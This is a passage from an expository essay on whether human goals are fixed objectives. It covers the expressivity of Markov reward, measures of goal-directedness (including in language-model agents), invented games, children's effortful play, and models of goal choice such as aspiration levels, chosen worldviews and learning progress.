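Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward. Shah's construction does not make this trivially true, though it might seem to. A goal picks out what somebody actually does and also sorts the things she might have done into better and worse, and rewards can fail to reproduce that sorting.

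Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, test the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest state and action and not on what came before. One of their definitions treats a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. (In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie.)

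"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that, for some tasks, no reward function that depends only on the current step can rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. Its main example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. Swapping the names of the actions in one state gives an equivalent task, in which a policy is acceptable if it takes the *same* action in both. A music student would face this task if she practised the cello or the piano every morning and every evening, and her teacher accepted any routine that kept to one instrument.

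Let *m*(C) and *m*(P) be the total discounted reward from all her mornings if she spends them on the cello or the piano, and let *e*(C) and *e*(P) be the same for her evenings. Both acceptable routines have to score higher than both mixed ones, so their sum must be higher too:

$$[m(C) + e(C)] + [m(P) + e(P)] > [m(C) + e(P)] + [m(P) + e(C)]$$

Both sides add up the same four numbers, so the inequality is false whatever the numbers are. Rewarding the cello in the evening helps the student who played it that morning and the student who didn't by the same amount. Abel and colleagues show that no reward function fits their example even if you change the discount factor or how actions lead from one state to another.

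If the state in the evening records what she played in the morning, a reward of 1 for repeating it expresses the teacher's wish. The limit therefore applies to rewards over a given set of states, and a modeller who is free to add information to the states can often avoid it. The flat model accounted for the change in the cello player's tastes in the same way.

Abel and colleagues found tasks like this in nearly every setting they tested. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward function could express each set. More sets had no such function when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, though they warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but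 no single one that works in all of them. For example, one reward function might fit a person's goal at work and another might fit it at home, with no single function fitting it in both places.

It remained to find out exactly which goals reward can express. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories. If the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, it has a utility function *u* over histories. A reward that depends on the whole history then follows easily: pay the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raises *u*. But such a reward may require a complete memory of the past. For a Markov reward the ranking must also satisfy a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Given the first four, it amounts to

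$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *t* · *h* is the history *h* with one extra experience *t* placed before it, *r*(*t*) is the reward for that experience, and γ(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1. The extra experience can add a constant and shrink the differences between the histories that follow, but it can't reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues prove that, on their reading of the hypothesis, a Markov reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold.

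The music teacher's preferences violate the fifth. Given a choice between the cello and the piano for the evening, he prefers whichever he played that morning.

Goals with a constraint can break the older conditions. Suppose the cello player wants as much music as possible, provided that her expected income covers the rent. She turns down a plan with a lot of music but a £200 shortfall, and chooses a duller plan that breaks even. She is then offered two coin tosses. One gives her either the musical plan or a dull job with a £200 surplus, and the other gives her either the duller plan or the same job. Both tosses cover the rent on average, so she prefers the one with more music. Mixing the same job into both options has reversed her preference, which violates the independence condition.

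Someone who can't compare security with beauty violates completeness. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. An alternative is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, including the music teacher's. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power requires violating at least one of their conditions.

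The limits show that "she maximises a reward" can be false once someone has specified the states and said that the reward depends only on them. None of this shows that people change their final goals. The theorem starts from an existing ranking, so it applies equally whether that ranking lasts a lifetime or a week.

### When the claim has content

So the claim that a person is an optimiser can't be tested without restrictions on the function they maximise. It seems important that the function is simple, stays the same, and predicts choices other than those used to construct it. Shah argues that if an agent maximises a function it explicitly represents, the function is probably fairly simple, and that simple functions are particularly likely to lead to behaviour that looks goal-directed.

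The original three-state table for the cello player does reasonably well by this standard. Suppose her employer offers her a promotion that raises the reward of the job from 5 to 6 before she resigns. Staying is now worth 60 and leaving 55.5, so the table predicts that she will stay. Shah's function can't predict her choice, because we can't write the function down without already knowing what she would do if offered the promotion.

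Stability matters because it is easy to fit a new function to each choice. Bowling and colleagues mention a familiar pattern from behavioural economics, in which a person might prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, then change her mind on the hundredth day and take the $100. If she maximised money with a constant daily discount factor γ, she would compare 110γ with 100 on both occasions and choose the same way. A theorist can keep the maximising description by adding a special reward for money received today. That would be reasonable if the same reward also predicted her other choices, such as when she eats cake or goes to the dentist, but not if it were added only where the theory had failed.

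The same standard applies to the disagreement over Kate. "She has always wanted something to live for" fits a surgeon, but it would have fitted a nun or a property developer just as well. As a fixed criterion, it is compatible with every change of goal because it predicts hardly any of them. A defender of fixed objectives could make a stronger case by stating in advance what makes a life worth living for Kate, in terms supported by her teenage choices, and then predicting what she will take up if she has to leave surgery. If such predictions kept succeeding, they would be real evidence against the moderate reading. If only vague criteria or lists of her past choices fitted her whole life, the moderate reading would look better, though a simple criterion might still exist that nobody had thought of.

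### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to turn this standard into a number, mostly because they want to know whether AI systems have goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a score for how well a utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. An agent can pursue a goal incompetently, so the method doesn't compare behaviour only with the best policy. It considers a range of policies, from random ones to optimal ones, and uses whichever predicts the agent best. In a Markov decision process this means adjusting β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann model. For a single choice among *n* actions, the score is

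$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_{\beta}(a) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where *a* is the action the agent takes and *P*<sub>β</sub>(*a*) is the probability that the Boltzmann model gives it. The second term is what a blind guess would achieve, so the score measures how much better than guessing we do by assuming the goal.

The cello player can leave, which is worth 54.5, or stay, which is worth 50. If she would leave every time, the best prediction gives leaving a probability close to 1, and the score approaches log 2, or about 0.69. If she would leave eight times in ten, the best β is about 0.31 and the score is 0.19. If she would leave half the time, the utility function predicts her choice no better than a coin toss, and the score is 0.

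The score is always relative to a utility function. If we could try any function, the twitching robot and everything else that behaves predictably would get the maximum score under Shah's. So someone has to decide in advance which functions are worth trying, and that decision must again favour simple ones.

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it lacks the ability, and a plain success rate doesn't distinguish the two. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a measure, published by Everitt and colleagues in 2025, that separates them by accounting for how capable the agent is at the skills a task requires. When they applied it to large language models, they found that goal-directedness was measurably distinct from performance and generalised across tasks. We would expect it to generalise if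 the measure captured something real rather than a quirk of one task.

Behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under the conditions listed in the 2026 paper. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments for the agent, and the agent must maximise its utility perfectly and carry its goal into each new environment without error. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. It therefore also examines the models' internals for representations related to the goal, to study the mechanism behind the behaviour as well as how the behaviour can be described.

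*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) rejects attempts to measure goal-directedness objectively. It argues that behavioural and mechanistic approaches both rest on doubtful assumptions, and that researchers who look inside a system must still decide what distinguishes a goal from everything else they find. It proposes instead to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many interacting agents.

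If "objective" means free of any assumption about which goals are plausible, this is hard to dispute after Armstrong and Mindermann's result. But that standard is very demanding. Two observers who agree on a list of candidate goals can compute the score, get the same answer, and test whether the winning goal predicts what the agent does next. They could fit one simple function to the cello player's choices before she resigned and see how well it predicts her choices afterwards. If it does badly, and a function with a different reward for playing does well, then "she came to want something new" is the better description, even though a flat model with six states could always be made to fit.

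## How people think up new goals

An observer can draw up a list of goals the cello player might have and test which one fits. She had no such list at her desk. The cello had to occur to her before she could compare it with her job, and models of choice usually start after that point. They have the form

$$g^* = \arg\max_{g \in G} U(g)$$

where *G* is the set of goals she might adopt and *U* gives each one a score. This is a model of which member of *G* she picks, and it leaves out how anything got into *G*. In Gershman's version the candidates are the states of the decision process, so the cello player of the three-state table can aim for the job, the lessons or playing. She can't aim to found an orchestra for retired accountants, because no state represents one. Gershman lists scaling his approach to vast goal spaces among the open questions.

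A defender of optimisation can reply that nobody has to list the set of possible goals. A few rules of grammar define infinitely many sentences, and a few rules might define infinitely many goals. The difficulty is then the set's size. If a goal is a string of five parts from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible goals, and someone who checked a million every second would need about 32 years. Any real agent scores only the goals its search finds. Two people with the same *U* could therefore lead very different lives because only one of them thought of learning the cello.

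Heylighen (2026) uses similar numbers in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* to argue for the stronger conclusion that nobody can specify a complete utility function. He reasons that interacting variables produce more possible outcomes than any physical computer could evaluate. The conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because a short rule, such as discounted return, can score outcomes that nobody has listed. The argument is more convincing against models in which an agent must compare every option before it chooses.

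### Target states, rewards and programs

The goals an agent can think up depend on how it represents goals. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, define a goal as a set of world states that would satisfy the agent equally well and that it wants to bring about by its own action. For a cellist, playing a Bach suite is a goal in this sense, because it would satisfy her equally well whatever the colour of the curtains. A sunny day isn't, because she can't produce one. Neither is "as much music as possible", because she would never reach a point where she had achieved it.

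Rolf and Asada also think that goals summarise rewards the agent already receives. They prove that any reward function can be rewritten as a measure of how close the effect of an action comes to a goal, plus terms that depend only on the action or only on the context. In one experiment they rewarded a learning system for what was visually striking, and it came to pick out its own hand and to treat objects as things to reach for. So a goal can be new to an agent even though the underlying reward never changed, which is how someone who thinks objectives are fixed could explain new goals.

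There are richer formats than a set of states. The examples here are invented, but the comparison follows Abel and Ho.

| Format | A goal in that format | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Target state | Be able to play a Bach suite | Whether the result holds, but not how she got there |
| Markov reward | 8 for each year of playing, 1 for each year of lessons | Degrees of success, but no condition on the past unless the state records it |
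| Temporal logic | Practise scales every day until the concert, then rest | Order and repetition in time |
| Reward program | A point for each piece learned, two if from memory, stop at ten pieces | Order and time, with scoring rules built from reusable parts |

Abel and Ho rate first-order logic, which can describe target states, as equal to Markov reward in expressiveness, and temporal logic and reward programs as more expressive. The music teacher who wanted the same instrument morning and evening could state his wish directly in temporal logic or as a reward program. But Markov rewards let an agent work out values one step at a time, as in the Bellman equation.

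Two goals can also require nearly the same behaviour but differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho compare "eat out less" with "cook at home more". The second is probably a better starting point for planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

An agent can build new goals from old ones only if it combines the goals themselves, not the behaviour they lead to. Suppose a rat has learned two paths to a big cheese, one that collects a small blue cheese on the way and another that collects a small pink one. If it averages the two paths, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. It has to form the goal of getting all three and then plan a new route.

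A badly designed extra reward can also undermine the original goal. A cellist who rewards herself whenever she plays better than the day before would earn the most reward by repeatedly getting worse and improving again. To prevent this, she needs a matching penalty for playing worse.

### Games invented in a virtual bedroom

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, collected goals that people made up and built a model to generate more. They placed online participants in a simulated child's bedroom containing balls, blocks and other objects, and asked each to invent a one-player game with a scoring system. Participants could explore the room first, and play and revise their game afterwards. Those who succeeded took 44 minutes on average. After exclusions, 98 games remained.

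They translated each game by hand into a program. Every program has "preferences", which describe what the player should do, and scoring rules. Some also have instructions for setting up the room or conditions for ending the game. In simplified form, throwing a ball into a bin looks like this:

```
throw-to-bin:
    once (player holds ball)
    hold (ball is moving and player is not holding it)
    once (ball is in bin)
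score: number of times throw-to-bin happens
```

"Once" requires something to be true at one moment, and "hold" requires it to stay true for a period. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone's play and count the points. Replacing the bin with the top shelf creates a new game, and so does requiring the player to stand on the rug.

People often reused the same parts in their games. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different patterns, ignoring which objects filled them, and the five most common made up 47.5% of all uses. Half of the patterns appeared only once. The researchers take this as evidence of creativity, though a pattern that appears once in 98 games might be fairly common in 10,000. The games also showed physical common sense. Participants proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, and a few proposed throwing blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

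The model needs some way to tell a good game from a bad one. It describes each game *g* by 89 features, φ(*g*), and computes a weighted sum, which the researchers call its fitness:

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

The features include the size of the program, whether any part is redundant, and whether players in 382 recordings had ever done the things it requires. To learn the weights θ, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by cutting out a random piece and growing a random replacement that obeyed the grammar. A demand that the ball end up in the bin might turn into a demand that the bed does. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

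$$-\log \frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)} + \sum_k e^{f(g_k^-)}}$$

where *g*⁺ is a human game and the *g*<sub>*k*</sub>⁻ are damaged ones. With a single damaged game that scores the same as the human one, this loss is 0.69. If the human game scores 2 points higher, it falls to 0.13.

The search began with random programs and no human games. It used the MAP-Elites algorithm with an archive of 2,000 cells, each for a different kind of game, such as one with two throwing elements and no stacking. At each step, the algorithm copied a game from the archive, altered it, sometimes by swapping parts with another game, and assigned the result to a cell. The new game stayed if its cell was empty or held a lower-scoring game. The variety came from the archive, since a search for the single highest score could settle on one kind of game. Of the 2,000 final games, 1,889 scored higher than the lowest-scoring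 human game, and 1,000 scored higher than the median human game.

Another 100 people then rated games without knowing who or what had made them. They saw 30 human games, 30 "matched" games that the model had put in the same cells, and 30 "unmatched" games from cells that no human game occupied. The language model GPT-4 helped turn all the programs into plain English, so that style wouldn't reveal who or what had made each game. These are the estimated differences on five of the seven measures, with standard errors, on the statistical model's scale rather than the questionnaire's five-point scale.

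| Measure | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.00 ± 0.33 | 1.04 ± 0.33 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 ± 0.27 | 1.02 ± 0.27 |
| Fun to watch | 0.14 ± 0.25 | 0.89 ± 0.26 |
| Creative | 0.23 ± 0.31 | 0.49 ± 0.32 |
| Human-like | 0.20 ± 0.27 | 1.40 ± 0.28 |

None of the differences between human and matched games was statistically significant, but Davidson and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the two indistinguishable. For human-likeness, the data are compatible with a human advantage of up to about 0.7, and raters agreed rather poorly, which makes real differences harder to detect. Still, the matched games clearly did well. The unmatched games did worse on every measure in the table except creativity, even though the researchers had dropped the ten with the lowest fitness. Their parts often made sense separately but not together, as when one game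 combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks.

Davidson and colleagues also found that the model's results became substantially worse when they removed the two features for physical feasibility, the features for how well a game's parts fit together, or the swapping of parts between games. Sampling programs at random from the grammar, with no search, did much worse. When the researchers fitted the weights to 78 games and held back 20, the results were comparable to the full model's, including for the kinds of game they had held back.

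### What the model optimises

This partly answers the worry about *G*. The model searched a language for describing games instead of choosing from a list, and it produced games that people found sensible and that differed from those it was trained on. Inventing goals is therefore compatible with optimisation, at least when the goals are games played in a bedroom.

The model doesn't show that people invent goals by optimising. It maximises resemblance to games that people made, and a participant in the bedroom had no reason to aim at that. She may have wanted to enjoy herself, or to earn the $2 bonus for a game that met the rules. She might have picked up a ball, looked around for something to throw it at, and stopped at the first idea that seemed all right. Games produced that way would still get high fitness scores, because the scores were fitted to whatever people came up with. Higher fitness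 also predicted lower creativity ratings, so the score seems to favour typical games over inventive ones.

The ablations are better evidence about people, though indirect. They show that this generator needs something like common sense and recombination to produce plausible games, and the human games show signs of both, but a different generator might not need either.

The researchers also did much of the inventing before the search began. They wrote the language after reading the participants' games, extended it when a game didn't fit, and chose the archive's categories from what participants had done. Holding back 20 games tests the weights but not the language, which they had designed after seeing all 98. A participant who thinks of something the language can't express has enlarged *G*, whereas the model can only explore it. This experiment can't show whether people have a fixed inner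 language that already covers everything they will ever think of.

It is also unclear how far the approach extends beyond games. Davidson and colleagues say that a truly abstract goal, such as doing well in school, has no obvious translation into a program. "An absorbing life" looks at least as hard to translate. Inventing a goal is also different from adopting it, because a participant could be paid for designing a good game and never want to play it again.

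### Children who take the long way round

Children often adopt the goals they invent, and some of these goals look pointless. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether children at play deliberately put in effort they could avoid. They first showed 24 children, mostly preschoolers, three stories in which one character did a task efficiently and another did it inefficiently, for example by hopping in circles towards a key. When asked who was playing, 14 children chose the inefficient character all three times, and nine did so twice.

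In the second experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds fetched things themselves. One room had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. The other had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, some within easy reach and some so high that children had to jump. Each child fetched from one room to help the experimenter and from the other as part of a game. In a third experiment, children searched for a ball that could be in a single drawer or in any of twelve, or for a musical button on either a two-button or an eight-button toy. Starting with the larger set counted as the choice that took more effort.

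| Task | Children | Costlier choice when the task was practical | Costlier choice in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching, both rooms | 38 | 7 (18%) | 25 (66%) |
| Stickers only | 19 per condition | 0 (0%) | 12 (63%) |
| Pencils only | 19 per condition | 7 (37%) | 13 (68%) |
| Searching, ages 4–5 | 40 | 9 (23%) | 24 (60%) |
| Searching, ages 4–5, replication | 40 | 10 (25%) | 30 (75%) |
| Searching, age 3 | 29 | 17 (59%) | 22 (76%) |

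The combined results for four- and five-year-olds are clear, but the pencil result on its own is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). Taking any pencil from the wall also counted as the harder choice, even one within easy reach. Gershman therefore overstates the result when he says that children told to play preferred to jump for the pencils. The three-year-olds mostly chose the larger search in both conditions, so their results don't show that play made a difference.

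Most of the older children could tell which search was easier, even if they chose the harder one for play. Before the playful search, the experimenter asked where they would look if they "really wanted" to find the target. About three-quarters of the children in each of the two samples correctly named the smaller set. Among those who had just chosen to play with the larger set, 15 of 24 in one sample and 21 of 30 in the other also named the smaller one.

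But the experimenter told the children to play, and in the fetching task she suggested "a game". Some children may have learned that games are supposed to be difficult and done what they thought she wanted. Chu and Schulz acknowledge this possibility but doubt that the wording explains the results, because nobody told the children how to make the tasks harder. Six went round the spiral twice, one went round five times, and another walked it backwards.

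### Efficient pursuit of an arbitrary goal

Children who chose the hard way usually went about it efficiently. All 13 children who took a pencil from the wall during play reached straight up for it. Of the 12 who took an indirect route to the stickers, 11 stayed within a footstep of the spiral. Among 22 children who chose the eight-button toy and didn't succeed at once, 18 tried the buttons in order round the circle.

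Chu and Schulz call this conditional rationality, meaning that the child efficiently pursues the goal she has set herself, however arbitrary it is. Her path along the spiral would be a mistake if she only wanted to get the stickers quickly, but it is close to optimal for her goal of following the spiral to the stickers.

Adults do the same. Gershman gives the example of Bruce Masters, who in 2014 held the record for the most pubs visited, at 46,495. He also cites an experiment by Cushman and Morris in which adults efficiently pursued a goal that had been rewarded before, even when this made their overall policy worse. People can be efficient in pursuing goals that aren't worth having. Gershman points out that people addicted to drugs can plan very effectively to get them.

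Explaining a child's route by her goal can be circular. If we may choose the goal after watching her, we can make any route look efficient, just as Shah's function makes any policy optimal. Chu and Schulz partly avoid this, because the spiral was on the carpet before the child arrived and the people who judged whether she kept to it didn't know the hypothesis. "Follow the path" is also a simple goal that predicts every step after the first few. It is harder to assess the child who went round five times, and at one point put the stickers back and set off again, because we would have to work out her goal from what she did.

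There is quite good evidence that people pursue goals efficiently, but it doesn't explain where the goals come from. Gershman suggests that children choose goals whose outcomes will teach them something, which would make the choice a kind of optimisation. Chu and Schulz doubt that rewards tied to learning are enough to explain these choices. They propose that people find it rewarding to alter their own utilities, because invented problems lead them to ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, similarly argue that even a foolish or unachievable goal gives structure to thinking, and that other people can use the resulting plans without sharing the original motive.

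Chu and Schulz describe their proposal as speculative. If it is right, it may help defenders of fixed objectives, who can say that the child was maximising the pleasure of inventing problems all along. But like the claim that Kate always wanted something to live for, this explanation fits both a child who walks the spiral backwards and one who goes round it five times, so it doesn't predict either.

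### Language and the goals of other animals

People seem to have a much wider range of goals than other animals, and the usual explanation is language and abstract thought. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* contrasts a small child who says "give toy" and then gives it with children of three or four, who have mastered tenses and can say that they will return a borrowed toy next Wednesday. The older children's intentions no longer have to lead to immediate action. The same ability lets a person intend to be a cellist in ten years.

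According to *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on monkeys and humans, the area at the very front of the human brain has expanded greatly. This expansion seems to go with an ability to connect things that are far apart in time or related only in meaning. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* argues that a fish can succeed at surviving because it looks only a short way into the future. People can work out that they will eventually fail at it, and they can want things to happen after their deaths, so they have a reason to put other goals ahead of survival.

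In *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, Chu observes that many animals play, but human play stands out for the diversity of its goals. Crows and monkeys make their play harder, for instance by balancing on unstable branches. Chu and Schulz argue that such handicaps stay close to the species' normal movements, whereas children will blow peas off a plate or cross a room without touching the floor.

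The evidence that language explains the difference is weaker than the evidence that the difference exists. Children's memory and planning also improve at three and four, so learning tenses may coincide with forming long-term intentions without causing it. Scrub jays can apparently think beyond the present without tenses. Babies explore with a purpose before they can talk. At eleven months, they bang objects that appeared to pass through a wall and drop objects that appeared to float. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, also cites young children as evidence that there is far more to intelligence than language. People could build goals from reusable parts in thought before they have words for them.

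The size of the difference is uncertain too. *The prefrontal cortex* describes a continuum between monkeys and humans, who share processes such as working memory, though these are much more developed in humans. Researchers also learn about human goals mostly by asking. Davidson and colleagues collected written descriptions, and Chu and Schulz told children to play. Researchers can't ask crows to do either, so they may miss some of the crows' goals.

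Language more clearly helps people pass goals on. The cello player didn't have to invent the cello or the idea of giving up a career for art, because other people had already put both into *G*. A crow has no comparable stock of ideas to draw on.

A larger *G* supports the premise that people can represent ends unconnected with their present needs, but not that the ends they settle on are free of innate drives. Heylighen describes how evolution gave animals internal tests that stand in for natural selection, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes them spit out a berry before it can poison them. People may judge even their most original ideas by such tests. For example, the cello is only a few centuries old, but the liking for music that made it attractive could be much older.

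## Models in which choosing a goal is itself an optimisation

If people judge possible goals by some inner test, choosing a goal may itself be optimisation. The agent would have a meta-level objective, a function that scores candidate goals instead of actions, and would adopt the goal with the highest score. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have built such models. They disagree about what the function rewards, but in each model the function exists before the agent makes its first choice.

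### How high to aim

Kurt Lewin, Tamara Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears built an early version in 1944. They were studying the level of aspiration, meaning the standard a person sets herself for her next attempt at a task, and they proposed that she chooses the level of difficulty with the highest value of

$$(\text{chance of success} \times \text{value of success}) - (\text{chance of failure} \times \text{cost of failure})$$

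Suppose the cello player has had a year of lessons and has to choose a piece for the summer concert (the numbers are invented).

| Piece | Chance of success | Value of success | Cost of failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk tune | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Minuet | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Concerto | 0.1 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.18 = 0.62 |

She chooses the minuet. The folk tune would earn her little credit and getting it wrong would be humiliating, whereas nobody would blame her for failing at the concerto.

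Oddly, the formula can lead people who dread failure to choose the hardest goal. If every failure hurt the cello player four times as much, the scores would be −0.3, 0 and 0.08, so she would attempt the concerto. The formula also explains why people choose harder goals after doing well. If another year of practice increases her chances to 0.98, 0.8 and 0.4, the concerto scores 3.08 and the minuet 3, so her goal becomes the concerto. The values and costs stay the same, as a defender of fixed objectives would expect.

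However, all three options are pieces for the cello, so she is using the formula to decide how high to aim in a pursuit she has already taken up. She could also use it to compare the cello with her job if she could put both on one scale, but it wouldn't explain why success at either has the value it does.

### Choosing an outlook from the one she has

Economists usually treat what people want as given. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), people instead adopt "worldviews", which shape how they judge their experiences. Nobody in the theory has a neutral standpoint from which to compare worldviews. A person judges a possible future partly by her current worldview and partly by the one she would have by then, and a trait called "mindset flexibility" determines how much weight each gets.

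Let λ be the weight on her present worldview *w*, so that a high λ means little flexibility. She scores a candidate worldview *w*′ by

$$S(w') = (1-\lambda)\,u_{w'}(x') + \lambda\,u_w(x')$$

where *x*′ is what she would do if she adopted *w*′, and *u*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*) is how good *x* seems to someone with worldview *w*. Say the cello player is a careerist who could become an artist:

| | Job | Cello |
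|---|---|---|
| As a careerist judges it | 5 | 1 |
| As an artist judges it | 2 | 8 |

If she remains a careerist and keeps her job, both terms use the careerist's 5, so the score is 5. If she becomes an artist and plays the cello, the score is 8(1 − λ) + λ. This is 5.9 when λ is 0.3, so she becomes an artist, but 3.8 when λ is 0.6, so she remains a careerist.

So her present outlook limits which outlooks she can choose. If λ were 1, she would judge the artist's life entirely as a careerist and see no reason to want it. If λ were 0, she would adopt whichever outlook made her happiest, even one she now finds contemptible. She also has to accept the behaviour that comes with the outlook she chooses. She can't adopt the artist's outlook to get the 8 and then stay at her desk, because an artist in her position would resign.

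Bernheim and colleagues prove that a long enough temporary ban on one activity can permanently change a person's worldview. Suppose λ is 0.6, the discount factor is 0.9, and the cello player learns that her firm is closing temporarily and she will have to play the cello until it reopens. If the closure will last one year, she does best to remain a careerist and put up with the cello. If it will last five years, she does better to become an artist at once, and she won't want to go back when the firm reopens.

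A person can also adopt in stages a worldview that she would have refused to adopt in one step. Suppose that as an artist she would rate the job 6 instead of 2, perhaps because she would stop comparing her salary with other people's. The artist's outlook is now the happier one whatever she does. With λ at 0.6, converting and leaving still scores only 3.8, against 5 for staying as she is, so the careerist won't do it. But the theory allows blends, and one that is 60% artist and 40% careerist rates the job 5.6 and the cello 5.2. With that outlook she would keep the job and enjoy it more. Adopting it scores 0.4 × 5.6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.24, which is better than 5, so she does. From there, becoming a full artist and leaving scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5.2 = 6.32, against 5.6 for staying as she is, so she resigns.

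Foresight only slows the careerist's change. Bernheim and colleagues prove that in cases like this, even a person who anticipates all her later choices moves by steps to the happier worldview, because some small step always makes the job more pleasant straight away without bringing her departure any nearer. If she can also choose her flexibility, she makes herself as inflexible as possible for as long as her outlook favours the job.

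These results are mathematical, and it would be hard to measure anyone's λ or find out how she would judge her job if she were an artist. The prediction about bans is easier to test. People who had to give up an activity for years should often not want it back, while those who had to give it up for a few weeks should still want it. But a theory of habit would predict much the same, so the test would have to measure how people judge the activity as well as how they behave.

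### Going where one is improving

Another proposal is that people choose goals for what they will learn. The rule is to work on the task with the highest learning progress, which is the rate at which someone's performance or predictions on a task improve. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* traces the idea to AI and robotics, where researchers used it to build agents that guide their own exploration.

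Here is how the rule would apply to four things the cello player might practise, again with invented numbers.

| Task | Correct last week | Correct this week | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scale she knows | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| A new study | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| A concerto far beyond her | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Guessing coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 0 |

She practises the study until she stops improving, then moves on. If she always practised whatever she did worst, she would stay on the concerto indefinitely, and if she always sought out what she couldn't predict, she would keep tossing coins. The best possible timetable would depend on how fast she will learn each task, which she can't know in advance, but she can measure her learning progress just by comparing this week with last week.

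*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people use such a rule. The 382 participants played an online game with four families of monsters. On each trial, a participant saw a monster from one family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food they liked. In the next, they differed in two features but only one mattered, and in the hardest learnable family both mattered. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it. Everyone played each family 15 times, then chose which family to play on each of 250 further trials.

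The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as they could about all the families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 to choose whatever they liked. The two groups did about equally well in the compulsory trials but used their free choices differently.

| Family | Told to learn for a test | Told to choose freely |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 21% | 33% |
| Two features, one relevant | 19% | 21% |
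| Two features, both relevant | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

Many participants challenged themselves without being asked. Fifty-two of those who could do as they liked mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of those who expected a test. The participants who learned most tended to choose families that were neither the easiest nor the hardest for them.

When Ten and colleagues fitted models to the choices, the models that included learning progress did best. But people also used their percentage of correct answers, mainly to avoid easy families. This may explain why the people told to learn still spent more than a third of their time on the one family that nobody could learn, where progress is zero on average. They may also have mistaken lucky guesses for progress, or needed time to be sure that there was no pattern.

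The difference between the groups is also hard to explain with a model that has one fixed meta-level objective. Both groups faced the same tasks and started out equally good at them, so they should have chosen similarly if they weighed progress and difficulty in the same way. The instructions seem to have changed the weights, and the model doesn't explain how. A defender of fixed objectives could say that everyone had a broader aim, such as doing what the experimenter wanted, and that the instructions only told them how to achieve it.

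Poli, Meyer and Mars found similar behaviour in a different task in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*. Participants sampled sequences of events from several environments. They stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress there. When they moved on, they favoured environments that looked new and those where they expected to learn more.

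How to calculate learning progress is still unsettled, however. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue from results in machine learning that the usual formula may be suboptimal, and that the size of a change should count whatever its direction. The two formulas differ for a cellist whose playing has got worse over the summer. Signed progress is negative for the pieces she has half forgotten, so she should avoid them, whereas absolute progress is positive and makes them attractive to her. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to distinguish such interpretations.

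### Progress before the first success

People sometimes make progress that their results don't show. Someone trying to open a combination lock fails every time until the last, so her measured performance stays at zero until then. But if she never repeats a combination, each failure leaves her fewer to try. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues suggest that people notice this "latent" progress and use it to choose goals.

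In one experiment, 175 students played an alchemist who makes potions. On each of 144 trials, the student picked one of six potions and then chose ingredients from a set of four, using each at most once. The flask filled only if the student picked the right ingredients in the right order. Some potions needed two ingredients, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes, and others needed all four, which gives 24. The students received no payment for success, and nobody told them to learn all the recipes.

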